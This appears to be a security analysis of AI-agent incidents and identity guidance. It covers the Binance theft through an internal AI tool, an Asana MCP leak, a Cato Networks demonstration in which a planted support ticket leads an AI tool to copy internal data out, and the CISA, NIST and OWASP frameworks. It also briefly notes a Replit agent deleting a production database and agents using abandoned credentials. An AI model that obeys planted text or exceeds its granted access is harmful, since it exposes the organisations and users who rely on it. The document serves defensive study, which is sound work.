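| 20 October | The attacker uses B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of Engineers A and C. A's computer holds a token for deploying containers. |
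| 29 October | The attacker logs on to C's computer, deploys a container with A's credentials and runs a malicious script. |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 UTC | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker. |
| 29 October, 23:56 UTC | The last unauthorised transfer takes place. |

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script ran against the wallet-signing service, which approves transfers. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attacker apparently didn't need one. If a service signs every request from a correctly deployed container, permission to deploy containers gives nearly as much power as holding the key.

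Several checks failed here, but the case fits best under the granting of permissions. One token on one engineer's computer was enough to place a program next to the signing service. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, later acknowledged that the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push that year. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reports that He Yi said the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted while Binance was introducing internal AI tools, although investigators had not established the final technical cause.

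A short-lived token would probably not have saved the money. Up to nine days passed between the theft of A's token and its use, so a ten-minute token would have expired, but the attacker controlled A's computer and could have waited there for a new one. Tying the token to a key in that computer's security chip would have stopped the attacker from using it on C's computer, though perhaps not on A's. An audience check would not have helped, because the attacker used the token for its intended purpose, deployment.

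Limits on the action look more promising. Binance could have required a second engineer to approve any new container that could reach the signing service. The signing service could also have capped transfers. A cap of 10 million XRP an hour, for example, would have stopped about 96% of the XRP that left in those four minutes. But the Straits Times reports that the attackers used 50 signing transactions to "manipulate the account" and that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke authorisations. If some of those transactions changed who could move the funds, the signing service would have needed a rule against such changes as well as a cap.

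The slow revocation was costly. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop every transfer, and money was still leaving almost four hours after the first theft. Companies often plan how to issue permissions but don't plan how to cancel them until an emergency. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses.

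Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the tool's access controls, and replaced the affected computers and credentials. It also plans to give employees only the information their jobs require, and has invited three outside companies to audit its security.

### What was new about the Binance theft

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other elements Segal lists are a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but much less time on how hackers can use the AI tools that companies give their staff.

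The published timeline supports the first half of this argument, since every step except the use of the AI tool is a familiar technique. The importance of the AI tool is harder to judge. Muncaster, Constantin and The Straits Times all report that it helped the attacker reach two more computers, but none explains how, and the right fix depends on how it happened. The tool may have had permission to run commands on colleagues' machines, in which case an ordinary remote-administration tool with the same permission would have been just as useful to the attacker. Or the attacker may have misled a model into doing something its designers had tried to prevent.

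Constantin opens by writing that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, which overstates the tool's role. In the detailed timeline, they used the tool nine days before the theft and then used stolen credentials against the signing service.

Segal also calls this the first large incident to put the question on the public record. That depends on whether one counts the earlier Drift thefts, which also abused the access of an AI product that the victims had chosen. The Drift thieves took the chatbot's tokens and didn't need the chatbot, whereas the Binance attacker used the AI tool itself. He Yi's admission suggests that a company in a hurry to make AI tools useful may give them access that it would have refused to an ordinary program.

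### Asana: the right user and the wrong data

Asana, which sells software for organising work, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot query a customer's Asana data. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's information to users from another. No outside attacker was involved. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the exposed data could include task details, project information, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

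According to UpGuard, a security company that quotes Asana's notices, the bug appeared to date from the first release, so the exposure lasted up to 34 days. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. It also offered them lists of the users whose data others might have read. The server came back online on 17 June.

Lyons, writing for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so the failed check has to be inferred. The users were presumably genuine, and each had a right to use the server. But the server failed to keep one customer's data separate from another's, which it should have done each time it returned a result. The failed check was therefore most likely the one on the action.

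Asana wrote to organisations with at least one user of the MCP server, and Security Boulevard describes the exposed data as limited to what the MCP user had permission to see. These details seem more consistent with a server that mixed up different users' results, for example by storing an answer and returning it to the wrong person, than with one that opened the whole database to everyone.

If the server looked up the wrong records, it could have prevented the exposure by comparing the organisation in the caller's token with the owner of each record before reading it. If it returned stored answers to the wrong people, that check would have passed, and the server would have needed to repeat it just before sending each answer. Neither a shorter-lived token nor an audience check would have helped, because a user with a new token for the correct server could have received the same data.

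In *Asana's MCP Bug Wasn't Unique*, Levy draws a different lesson, that companies are giving agents powerful tools without guardrails or identities of their own. The point about guardrails is fair. Separate agent identities would have made the logs clearer, but Asana's users already signed in, so the server should have been able to identify the organisation behind each request without them.

### Apache Doris: a missing check behind the tool server

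Tool servers can also fail at the link to the system behind them. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed MCP servers for databases and found vulnerabilities in those for Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS. It says the common fault was missing or faulty security validation between the MCP server and its back end. The Doris flaw is an SQL injection vulnerability, listed as CVE-2025-66335.

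A caller with permission to use the tool could therefore make the database do something the tool wasn't meant to allow. This is another failed check on the action, since the caller's identity and token could both be valid. A vulnerability record doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw. The 15,000 GitHub stars that Akamai lists for Doris don't show how many people were at risk either, because they measure interest in the database more than use of its tool server.

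The usual defence is to keep commands and data apart. This works for a tool that takes a customer number as its argument, but less well for one that lets a model write its own database queries, because the argument is itself a command. The server then has to analyse the whole query and refuse anything outside a permitted set.

The operator can also limit the damage without relying on the server's code, by having the server sign in to the database with an account that can only read a few reporting tables. An injected command then can't delete anything or read the payroll. Replacing that account's password every ten minutes wouldn't help, because the attacker never needs to see it.

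### A planted support ticket and a trusted publisher

In June 2025, Willison (2025) summarised a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks that closely resembles the planted paragraph in ticket 4182. It targeted the new MCP server from Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work and support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee then uses a connected AI tool to process it. The model follows the instructions with the employee's privileges, and can alter internal data or copy it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

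Willison calls this a "lethal trifecta" attack because the system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The employee is genuine and has permission to read internal data and answer tickets. Neither a short-lived token nor an audience check would stop the attack, because every request comes from the right program during a normal working session.

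To stop this attack, the tool could refuse to write internal data into a ticket that an outsider can see, or ask the employee to confirm the exact text first. Refusing would block many useful replies, since support staff often need internal records to answer questions. Asking for confirmation depends on the employee reading each reply. The demonstration shows that giving a tool access to both internal data and tickets that outsiders can see is dangerous, but not that anyone has used this attack against a customer.

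The publisher of the postmark-mcp package added code to it that stole users' email. None of the three checks failed in the usual sense, because users trusted a publisher who then abused that trust. Checking the publisher's identity would have given the correct answer, and an email tool needs permission to handle email. A sandbox could have blocked the stolen messages if they left through a separate connection, but if they left as extra copies of ordinary email, the mail service would have had to check the recipients.

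### The cases by failed check

The last three columns are inferences from the published accounts.

| Check that failed | Case | Short-lived credential | Audience check | Rule on the action or its arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Some help, but thieves also sought refresh tokens | No help | Could have blocked bulk exports |
| Grant of permission | Binance, October 2026 | Little help while the attacker controlled the engineer's computer | No help | Could have capped the loss |
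| Check on the action | Asana, May to June 2025 | No help | No help | Would probably have prevented the exposure |
| Check on the action | Apache Doris flaw, CVE-2025-66335 | No help | No help | Would have blocked forbidden queries |
| Check on the action | Atlassian demonstration, June 2025 | No help | No help | Could have kept internal data out of the ticket |
| None of the three | postmark-mcp | No help | No help | Might have caught unknown recipients |

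An audience check would not have prevented any of these six cases. Dissanayaka calls audience confusion the most common exploit in production. The cases don't support that claim, but they are too few to refute it.

The last column looks better than it should because it is easy to write a rule against an attack after reading about it. Researchers likewise found it easy to write good rules for benchmarks they had already seen. Before October 2026, somebody at Binance would have had to decide that the signing service needed a limit, choose a figure and accept that it would sometimes delay large but legitimate withdrawals.

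### What case reports leave out

The organisations that know most about an incident often have reasons to describe it narrowly. When Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August 2025, it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but didn't say that anyone had stolen them. Customers learned of the theft from Google six days later. Binance's first statement was about an engineer's laptop and a container. Its 3 November report mentioned the AI tool, and the loosened permissions came up only at the end of that month. An analysis written in the first week of either incident would have misclassified it or missed a cause.

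Some outside experts work for vendors, which, like the survey sponsors, have a reason to publish cases that their products address. Segal's company makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, and the Binance attackers used a fake video interview. Foulger wrote *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (2026), a retrospective on the Drift thefts, for Darktrace, which sells threat-detection software.

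The headline numbers also tend to be upper limits, not counts of confirmed harm. Google's figure of 700 organisations covers those "potentially" affected, and Asana's figure of 1,000 customers covers those whose data others might have seen.

Little is published about blocked attacks. Binance reports that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but the published accounts don't show which controls stopped them, so readers can't tell whether its identity checks failed once in 58 attempts or were irrelevant to most of them. Attackers may also gain useful information before an attack is stopped. Binance detected the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets, and they targeted the same engineer again four months later.

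Mistakes by an organisation's own agents are probably the least reported incidents. If an agent deletes the wrong files, a company that restores them from a backup may have no duty to tell anyone. Far more organisations reported agent incidents in the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey than appear in the public record.

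## What governments and standards bodies recommend

Governments issued a good deal of advice on AI agents in 2026, much of it about weaknesses like the ones in these incidents. Most of it is voluntary. The advice is expert judgement based on long experience with ordinary software, on existing security frameworks and on public comments, but not on tests of the recommended controls.

### Joint guidance from six agencies

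The most detailed document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It addresses governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents.

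The guidance creates no legal duties, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. It could still matter, because a customer or an insurer can ask a company why it ignored the advice of five governments.

The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and give no figures for how well any control works. They admit that current methods of testing agents can leave gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The document lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so a small company has to work out for itself where to start.

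### The procurement scenario

In one scenario, an organisation uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

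The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. Their own recommendations would probably have affected the attack as follows.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Separate keys for each agent | Little, because the attacker works through the genuine agent |
| Mutual TLS on every call | Little, because both ends of the connection are genuine |
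| Refusing agents and keys that aren't in a registry | None until somebody discovers the attack and removes the agent's entry |
| Access limited to the task | Could have put the contracts out of reach |
| A policy decision on every call | Could have blocked a payment to an unfamiliar bank account |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Could have stopped a payment if the approver noticed something wrong |
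| Logs that agents can't alter | Would have preserved evidence but stopped nothing |

Identity controls would have helped least here. They would have helped more if the compromised tool had needed to call the financial systems under its own identity, because those systems could then have refused its requests.

### An identity for every agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They also want agents to use mutual TLS for every call to a service or another agent.

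Mutual TLS doesn't by itself stop a sender from later denying that it sent a message, although the agencies say it ensures this property, called non-repudiation. Mutual TLS proves to the tool server which program is at the other end of the connection, but the two programs then protect their messages with keys that they both hold, so the tool server could have invented any message in its own records. To prove to an auditor that the operations agent ordered a restart, the company needs the agent's signature on the command. The agencies recommend signed commands in a separate part of the document.

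Each organisation should also keep a trusted registry that ties every agent to an approved role. It should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and deny access to any unlisted agent or key. Many companies would need a lot of preparation before enforcing this rule. Most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey had found unknown agents in their systems, and people may depend on some of those agents for their work.

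The agencies also note that some agents create sub-agents on their own. If each sub-agent needs its own identity and registry entry, software has to register it within moments. An attacker who took over an agent that can register others could add their own agents, so the registration service would have to limit each new agent to a subset of its parent's permissions.

### Decisions on every call and records of every grant

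The agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts. In another of their scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions when it calls sensitive account functions. Because the agent isn't isolated from the others, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

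The agencies recommend a central decision point that checks identity and permission for each request. This adds relatively little delay, because a policy decision takes far less time than a model call. They also recommend a fresh cryptographic proof of identity for privileged calls, credentials issued only when needed for high-impact actions, and proof that agents are running unmodified code. A genuine agent misled by planted text can still provide all of these proofs, so the decision about whether to allow the action itself matters most.

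The guidance on delegation is loosely worded. It says to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges or starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this would let an agent delegate without approval as long as the delegation expires and leaves a record. The safer reading is that an agent may never change its own privileges, and that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record.

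For the staging restart, a grant chain might look like this:

1. The engineer lets the operations agent read logs and restart staging until 15:00.
2. The operations agent lets a sub-agent read staging logs until 14:05.

An investigator could follow this chain from a log request back to the engineer. Software could also check that each grant is narrower than the one before it and expires no later. The agencies don't specify a format for the record, and OAuth has no common rules for one yet.

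### Keeping control of a running agent

The guidance uses a scenario about software updates to show why its section on operating agents matters. An organisation gives an update agent permission to write anywhere in the file system. When an insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both.

Several of the recommended controls could have protected the logs. The organisation could have checked whether the person making the request belonged to the right group, kept agents in an isolated environment where they couldn't write to logs, or required a human to approve every log deletion.

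The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples are system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network). Egress is too broad a category, because an agent that uses a tool server outside the company sends data out with every call. Its users would soon face the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. Requiring approval only for new destinations would be more practical.

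The agencies suggest that several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a human should also have to agree when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is a weaker safeguard than agreement between people, because a planted instruction may mislead all the agents if they run on the same model and read the same ticket.

The agencies also advise operators to monitor tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and every change of identity or privilege. They recommend several independent monitoring systems, and alerts when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, software should restrict its permissions automatically. The agencies concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that the logs are often huge and repetitive. Automatic restriction is therefore more useful than human monitoring when an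 action takes seconds, although an attacker could trigger it on purpose to disable an agent the company needs.

### The advice to stay with low-risk tasks

The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of handing it to an agent.

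This advice is in tension with the rest of the document, in which the agencies begin by noting that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and later give rules for high-stakes actions. They partly reconcile the two in the conclusion, where they advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, expand gradually, and put the ability to contain and reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards and testing mature. They give no date for this and no test for deciding when it has happened.

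The recommendations also leave each organisation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Restarting a staging service probably qualifies as low-risk, but the risk of a task depends on what else the agent can do. The Atlassian demonstration, for example, used the seemingly harmless task of answering support tickets to reach a company's internal data.

### NIST's two requests for advice

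NIST is still gathering material for its own guide to agent identity. It made two requests for advice in early 2026, which articles sometimes treat as one. The first, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 8 January and asked about agent security in general. The second, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was a draft concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. It came out in February and asked specifically about identity and permissions, and comments closed on 2 April.

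The concept paper is mostly a list of questions, and they show how much NIST considered unsettled:

- Should an agent's identity last, or should it change with each task?
- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should a company issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can a company apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a particular action, or convey what it intends?
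- How can logs tie an action to the human who authorised it, in a form that nobody can alter?
- Once a prompt injection has succeeded, what limits the damage?

Data can become more sensitive when an agent combines it. Suppose the engineer may read a list of confidential projects with their start dates and a list of payments to suppliers. By comparing the dates, an agent could work out which supplier is working on which project, even if the engineer has no right to know. The information-flow rule described earlier, which limits a result to recipients allowed to see both inputs, would permit the answer because the engineer may read both lists. Preventing the disclosure requires a rule about combining the lists.

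Booth and colleagues proposed to build on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. Two others on their list address problems that those three do not solve. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, so a company that retires the operations agent could delete its ticket, deployment and cloud accounts together. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and policies as a graph and can change permissions in response to events. For example, it could withdraw an agent's permission to send email outside the company as soon as the agent reads the payroll.

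The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources but said a later stage might cover public-facing agents.

### What NIST heard

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has published a summary of these comments on a new online hub and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

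NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies to the January request. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to publish practical guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

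Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews the same replies and finds a consensus that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63) are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others asked for agents to have their own verifiable credentials and limited permissions, and for revocation at machine speed.

People who answer such requests choose to do so, and some have products to sell. Okta sells identity software, and SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds identity wallets and credential platforms. Their agreement that agents need better identity systems is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Their view that the existing guidelines are incomplete is more useful, because NIST wrote those guidelines and can check the gaps for itself.

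### Five bad practices

In August 2026, NIST published a blog post on identity practices that it considers dangerous for agents. The topics came from comments on the concept paper and from wider discussions with industry. The post contains no measurements and is not binding.

| Practice | Why NIST objects | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a person's credentials with an agent | Nobody can tell who acted | A separate identity for the agent, tied to its user or operator |
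| Static, long-lived credentials | Anyone who obtains a copy can use it | Short-lived tokens with narrow scopes and a specific audience |
| Broad access | Agents try many routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data | Narrower permissions and a search for forgotten credentials |
| Running an agent under a local user account | The agent can do whatever the user can | A hardened agent program or a sandbox |
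| Relying on human approval | People approve requests without reading them | Fewer requests, and plans that a person approves in advance |

Local accounts deserve particular attention because many developers prefer to work on their own computers. If an engineer starts an operations agent in a terminal on a laptop, it normally runs with the engineer's own account, so it can read the engineer's files and use any keys saved there. The company's central registry may have no record of the agent. It also lacks many of the protections that a cloud platform supplies, such as separate containers, unless somebody sets them up.

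NIST also warns that limiting an agent's own permissions may not be enough, because an agent trying to finish its task may find and use an abandoned credential. A company therefore has to remove old credentials throughout its systems, as well as those it gave to the agent.

The advice is weakest for consumers. When a customer's agent logs in to a shop with the customer's password, the shop has no control over the agent and may mistake it for a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkeys, is working on credentials for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

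A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST (2026) had already published its final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, so a company can use them for agents without waiting for the NCCoE project.

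Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government doesn't yet have a unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Three months earlier, two US agencies had co-signed the advice to keep a trusted registry. Without a unified system, an agency can keep its own registry but can't use it to recognise an agent from another department.

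### Control catalogues, ETSI and Singapore

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and adding detail. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. These could eventually influence practice more than the blog posts, because federal agencies and their auditors already work from the catalogue.

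NIST released a preliminary draft of the broader Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The draft is organised around NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework and covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. Permissions for agents are a small part of it. A company that plans to adopt the profile or the overlays should check for later drafts first.

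The European standards body ETSI publishes EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which grew out of a British government code of practice. It covers AI systems in general, including agents, from design to disposal. Its most relevant requirement is that an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that somebody should assess the risk of granting them. Many of its requirements use "shall", which makes it easier to audit than a list of best practices, but a company has to comply only if a law or contract requires it.

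Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released a draft addendum on agentic AI to its guidelines for securing AI systems for public comment in October 2025. In this voluntary guidance, the agency asks system owners to map an agent's workflow and look for points where untrusted data could lead to a harmful action. For the operations agent, the map would connect the public support form to `delete_database`, a path that a list of the agent's permissions wouldn't show.

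### Are existing identity standards enough?

NIST argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. Shared passwords and stolen long-lived tokens caused serious incidents long before agents existed. OAuth and SPIFFE already support short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and DPoP makes many stolen tokens useless. NIST accepts that these standards will have to evolve, but it wants new protocols for agents to build on them.

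Past incidents support this diagnosis. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens, and the Binance thieves used a deployment permission that would have been too broad for any program. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that attendees at the IETF's November meeting also spent much of their time on familiar problems. Flanagan, an identity specialist, thinks AI makes some poorly solved problems appear faster and at greater scale.

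In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, Mackoul (2026) describes securing agents as in many ways fundamentally different from past cybersecurity problems. Several readers raise more specific objections in comments on the NIST post. These are arguments rather than research, and some come from companies with competing designs.

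One commenter objects that agents choose their actions while they run, so an agent can switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different data source after someone has authorised it. Even if every identity is known and every permission is valid, nobody can tell whether the agent is still doing what that person wanted.

With the existing standards that NIST mentions, a company doesn't have to rely on a permission granted at the start of a task. Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens can carry the details of a particular action, and AuthZEN lets software request a new decision on every call. But these standards only communicate decisions. Someone still has to write a rule that separates the actions a task needs from the ones it doesn't, and Progent's poor results on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks suggest that writing this rule is the hard part.

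The critics are therefore right that identity standards don't solve the problem of agents choosing what to do at run time, but a new identity standard wouldn't necessarily solve it either. An agent with a perfect identity document and a badly written policy could still delete the wrong database. Companies still need a way to express what a task allows, which they could add to OAuth or to a replacement.

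The objection about delegation between organisations is harder to answer. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company developing its own approach, argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including those of their administrators, key storage and infrastructure. Suppose a buyer's agent orders a part through a supplier's agent, which books delivery through a courier's agent. The buyer can check the supplier's certificate, but it also depends on how well the supplier and the courier protect their keys.

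These risks accumulate. If each organisation in a chain has a probability p of a serious compromise in a given year, and the compromises are independent, the probability that at least one of n organisations suffers one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, this is about 6% for three organisations and 18% for ten. The 2% is invented, but the figure would also rise with the number of organisations at other values of p. Hushmesh proposes a new architecture in which cryptographic links let each party verify the people, software and organisations behind an agent.

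Existing standards can handle some of these cases. WIMSE lets a company list in advance which outside issuers it trusts, and contracts can assign responsibility for failures. This works for a few regular suppliers but poorly for agents that find new partners while they work. Cryptographic links would help the company learn whom it depends on, but not whether the courier's administrators are careful or honest. NIST has largely postponed this problem, and its argument is much stronger for agents inside one company.

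The OpenID Foundation (2026) sees a gap between what agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. Agents need detailed permission decisions, but the systems that would make them are still maturing. Zhou and colleagues' tests of OAuth tool servers fit this view, because many of the flaws they found involved protections that the standards already describe but that were optional or badly implemented.

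Better records of delegation would also reduce the privacy of the people agents act for. At the November IETF meeting, the AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) session discussed how to trace what agents do for others. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent implies for the person it acts for. If an agent books a medical appointment through three services and passes along a full grant chain, all three may learn who the patient is, even if only the clinic needs the name. A design could give each service a different identifier for the same person and let only an investigator link them, but someone would have to hold the key for doing so.

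The NCCoE's planned demonstration could settle part of the dispute, because its engineers intend to build working examples from commercial products. If they can give an agent narrow permissions for a task it plans as it goes, NIST's position will look much stronger. The demonstration excludes outside agents, so it won't show whether the same standards work between organisations that don't already trust each other.

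## Industry frameworks, and all the frameworks compared control by control

Companies that deploy agents before NIST finishes its demonstration can also use voluntary frameworks from industry groups. Some of these list threats, some catalogue controls for auditors to look for, and others give principles for designing a system. A threat list may leave out a control because another document covers it, so a gap isn't necessarily a mistake.

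### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community, led by a non-profit foundation, that publishes free security guidance. In December 2025 it released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of threats and recommended mitigations. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts helped develop it.

Descope, which sells identity software, quotes one mitigation for each of the ten entries. The table puts them in plainer words.

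| Entry | What goes wrong | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | Least privilege, and human approval for actions that change the goal |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use | Temporary credentials that expire right after use |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent gains authority through inherited or delegated credentials | A short-lived, narrow token for each task, and permission limits for each agent's identity |
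| ASI04 Supply chain | A tool, server or outside agent is malicious or altered | Mutual authentication and attestation |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code | Human approval for runs with elevated permissions, and controls by role and action |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory | Only authenticated, curated sources, and access checks for each task |
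| ASI07 Insecure communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | Encryption and mutual authentication, with separate credentials for each agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Short-lived credentials for each run, and a rule check on every high-impact tool call |
| ASI09 Trust exploitation | A person believes a misleading agent | Visual cues that prompt people to question high-impact actions |
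| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | Kill switches and fast revocation of credentials |

Descope concludes that every threat on the list has an identity-related mitigation, but the one it quotes for ASI09 isn't identity-related. A label such as "low certainty" might make an engineer reconsider, but it doesn't identify anyone or limit any permission. Descope also accepts that ASI04, ASI05 and ASI06 are mostly handled by measures outside its own identity product, such as sandboxes and checks on software suppliers.

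*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published at the launch, describes the risks as real experiences rather than theory. It names an example for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI03, the entry on identity. The examples include an attack that a security research firm demonstrated on AutoGPT, an early agent program (ASI05), and an actual incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database (ASI10).

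### When one agent inherits another's authority

ASI03 covers several ways for an agent to end up with too much authority. It may reuse a stored credential, inherit a role from another agent, or receive a wider delegation than anyone intended. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives an example involving GitHub, where developers keep their code:

1. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token because it manages the settings of code repositories.
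2. It hands part of a job to a coordinating agent that should have fewer permissions, and the token leaks across in the handover.
3. An attacker sends the coordinating agent a crafted request.
4. The coordinating agent uses the inherited token to delete a private repository or make it public.

This is a confused deputy that acquired its authority by accident. A short token lifetime would help only if the token expired before the attacker's request arrived. An audience check wouldn't help, because GitHub is the token's intended audience. Tying the token to the coding assistant's private key, as DPoP does, would stop the coordinating agent from using it, unless the key leaked too. A narrow scope would limit the damage in any case. If the job was to change one repository's description, the token shouldn't have been able to delete anything.

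An attacker can also create an identity instead of borrowing one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes attackers who register an agent under a name such as "Admin Helper" so that other agents will trust it. A registry that ties each name to an approved owner and role would make this harder.

PointGuard AI, another vendor, recommends credentials limited to one task and a short time, authorisation for each action, and "signed intent envelopes". These are signed statements of purpose that stop an agent from using an old token or using one outside its intended context. They resemble the signed operations in SUDP and have the same weakness, because a vague statement such as "repository maintenance" might still cover the deletion.

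### Catalogues, design guides and attack techniques

The first version of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, including identity and access management. The matrix was developed from the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, which includes least privilege (IAM-05), revocation when someone's role changes (IAM-07) and unique identifiers for users (IAM-13). Auditors knew these controls before agents became common, but when applying them to agents they have to decide whether "user" means the engineer, the operations agent or both.

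MAESTRO, which the Alliance published in February 2025, is a method for finding threats in a particular system. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace of agents and services around it. A team looks for threats within each layer and attacks that cross between layers. For the operations agent, this analysis should reveal a path from the public support form, through the ticket data, to the `delete_database` tool. MAESTRO isn't designed for choosing a token lifetime and is of little help with it.

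Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in 2023 as a set of general principles and later extended it to agents. In a 2025 companion paper, Díaz, Kern and Olive set out three principles: an agent should have clearly identified human controllers, its powers should be limited, and people should be able to observe its actions and planning. They recommend combining fixed rules, which ordinary software enforces outside the model, with defences that rely on a model's judgement. Enforcing fixed rules outside the model closely matches the reference-monitor principle.

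The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under its 2025 principles, which are similar to Google's, agents should be accountable to people, have firm limits and leave records that others can verify. Both sets of principles are design guides, so a company that accepts them all must still choose its own protocols and settings.

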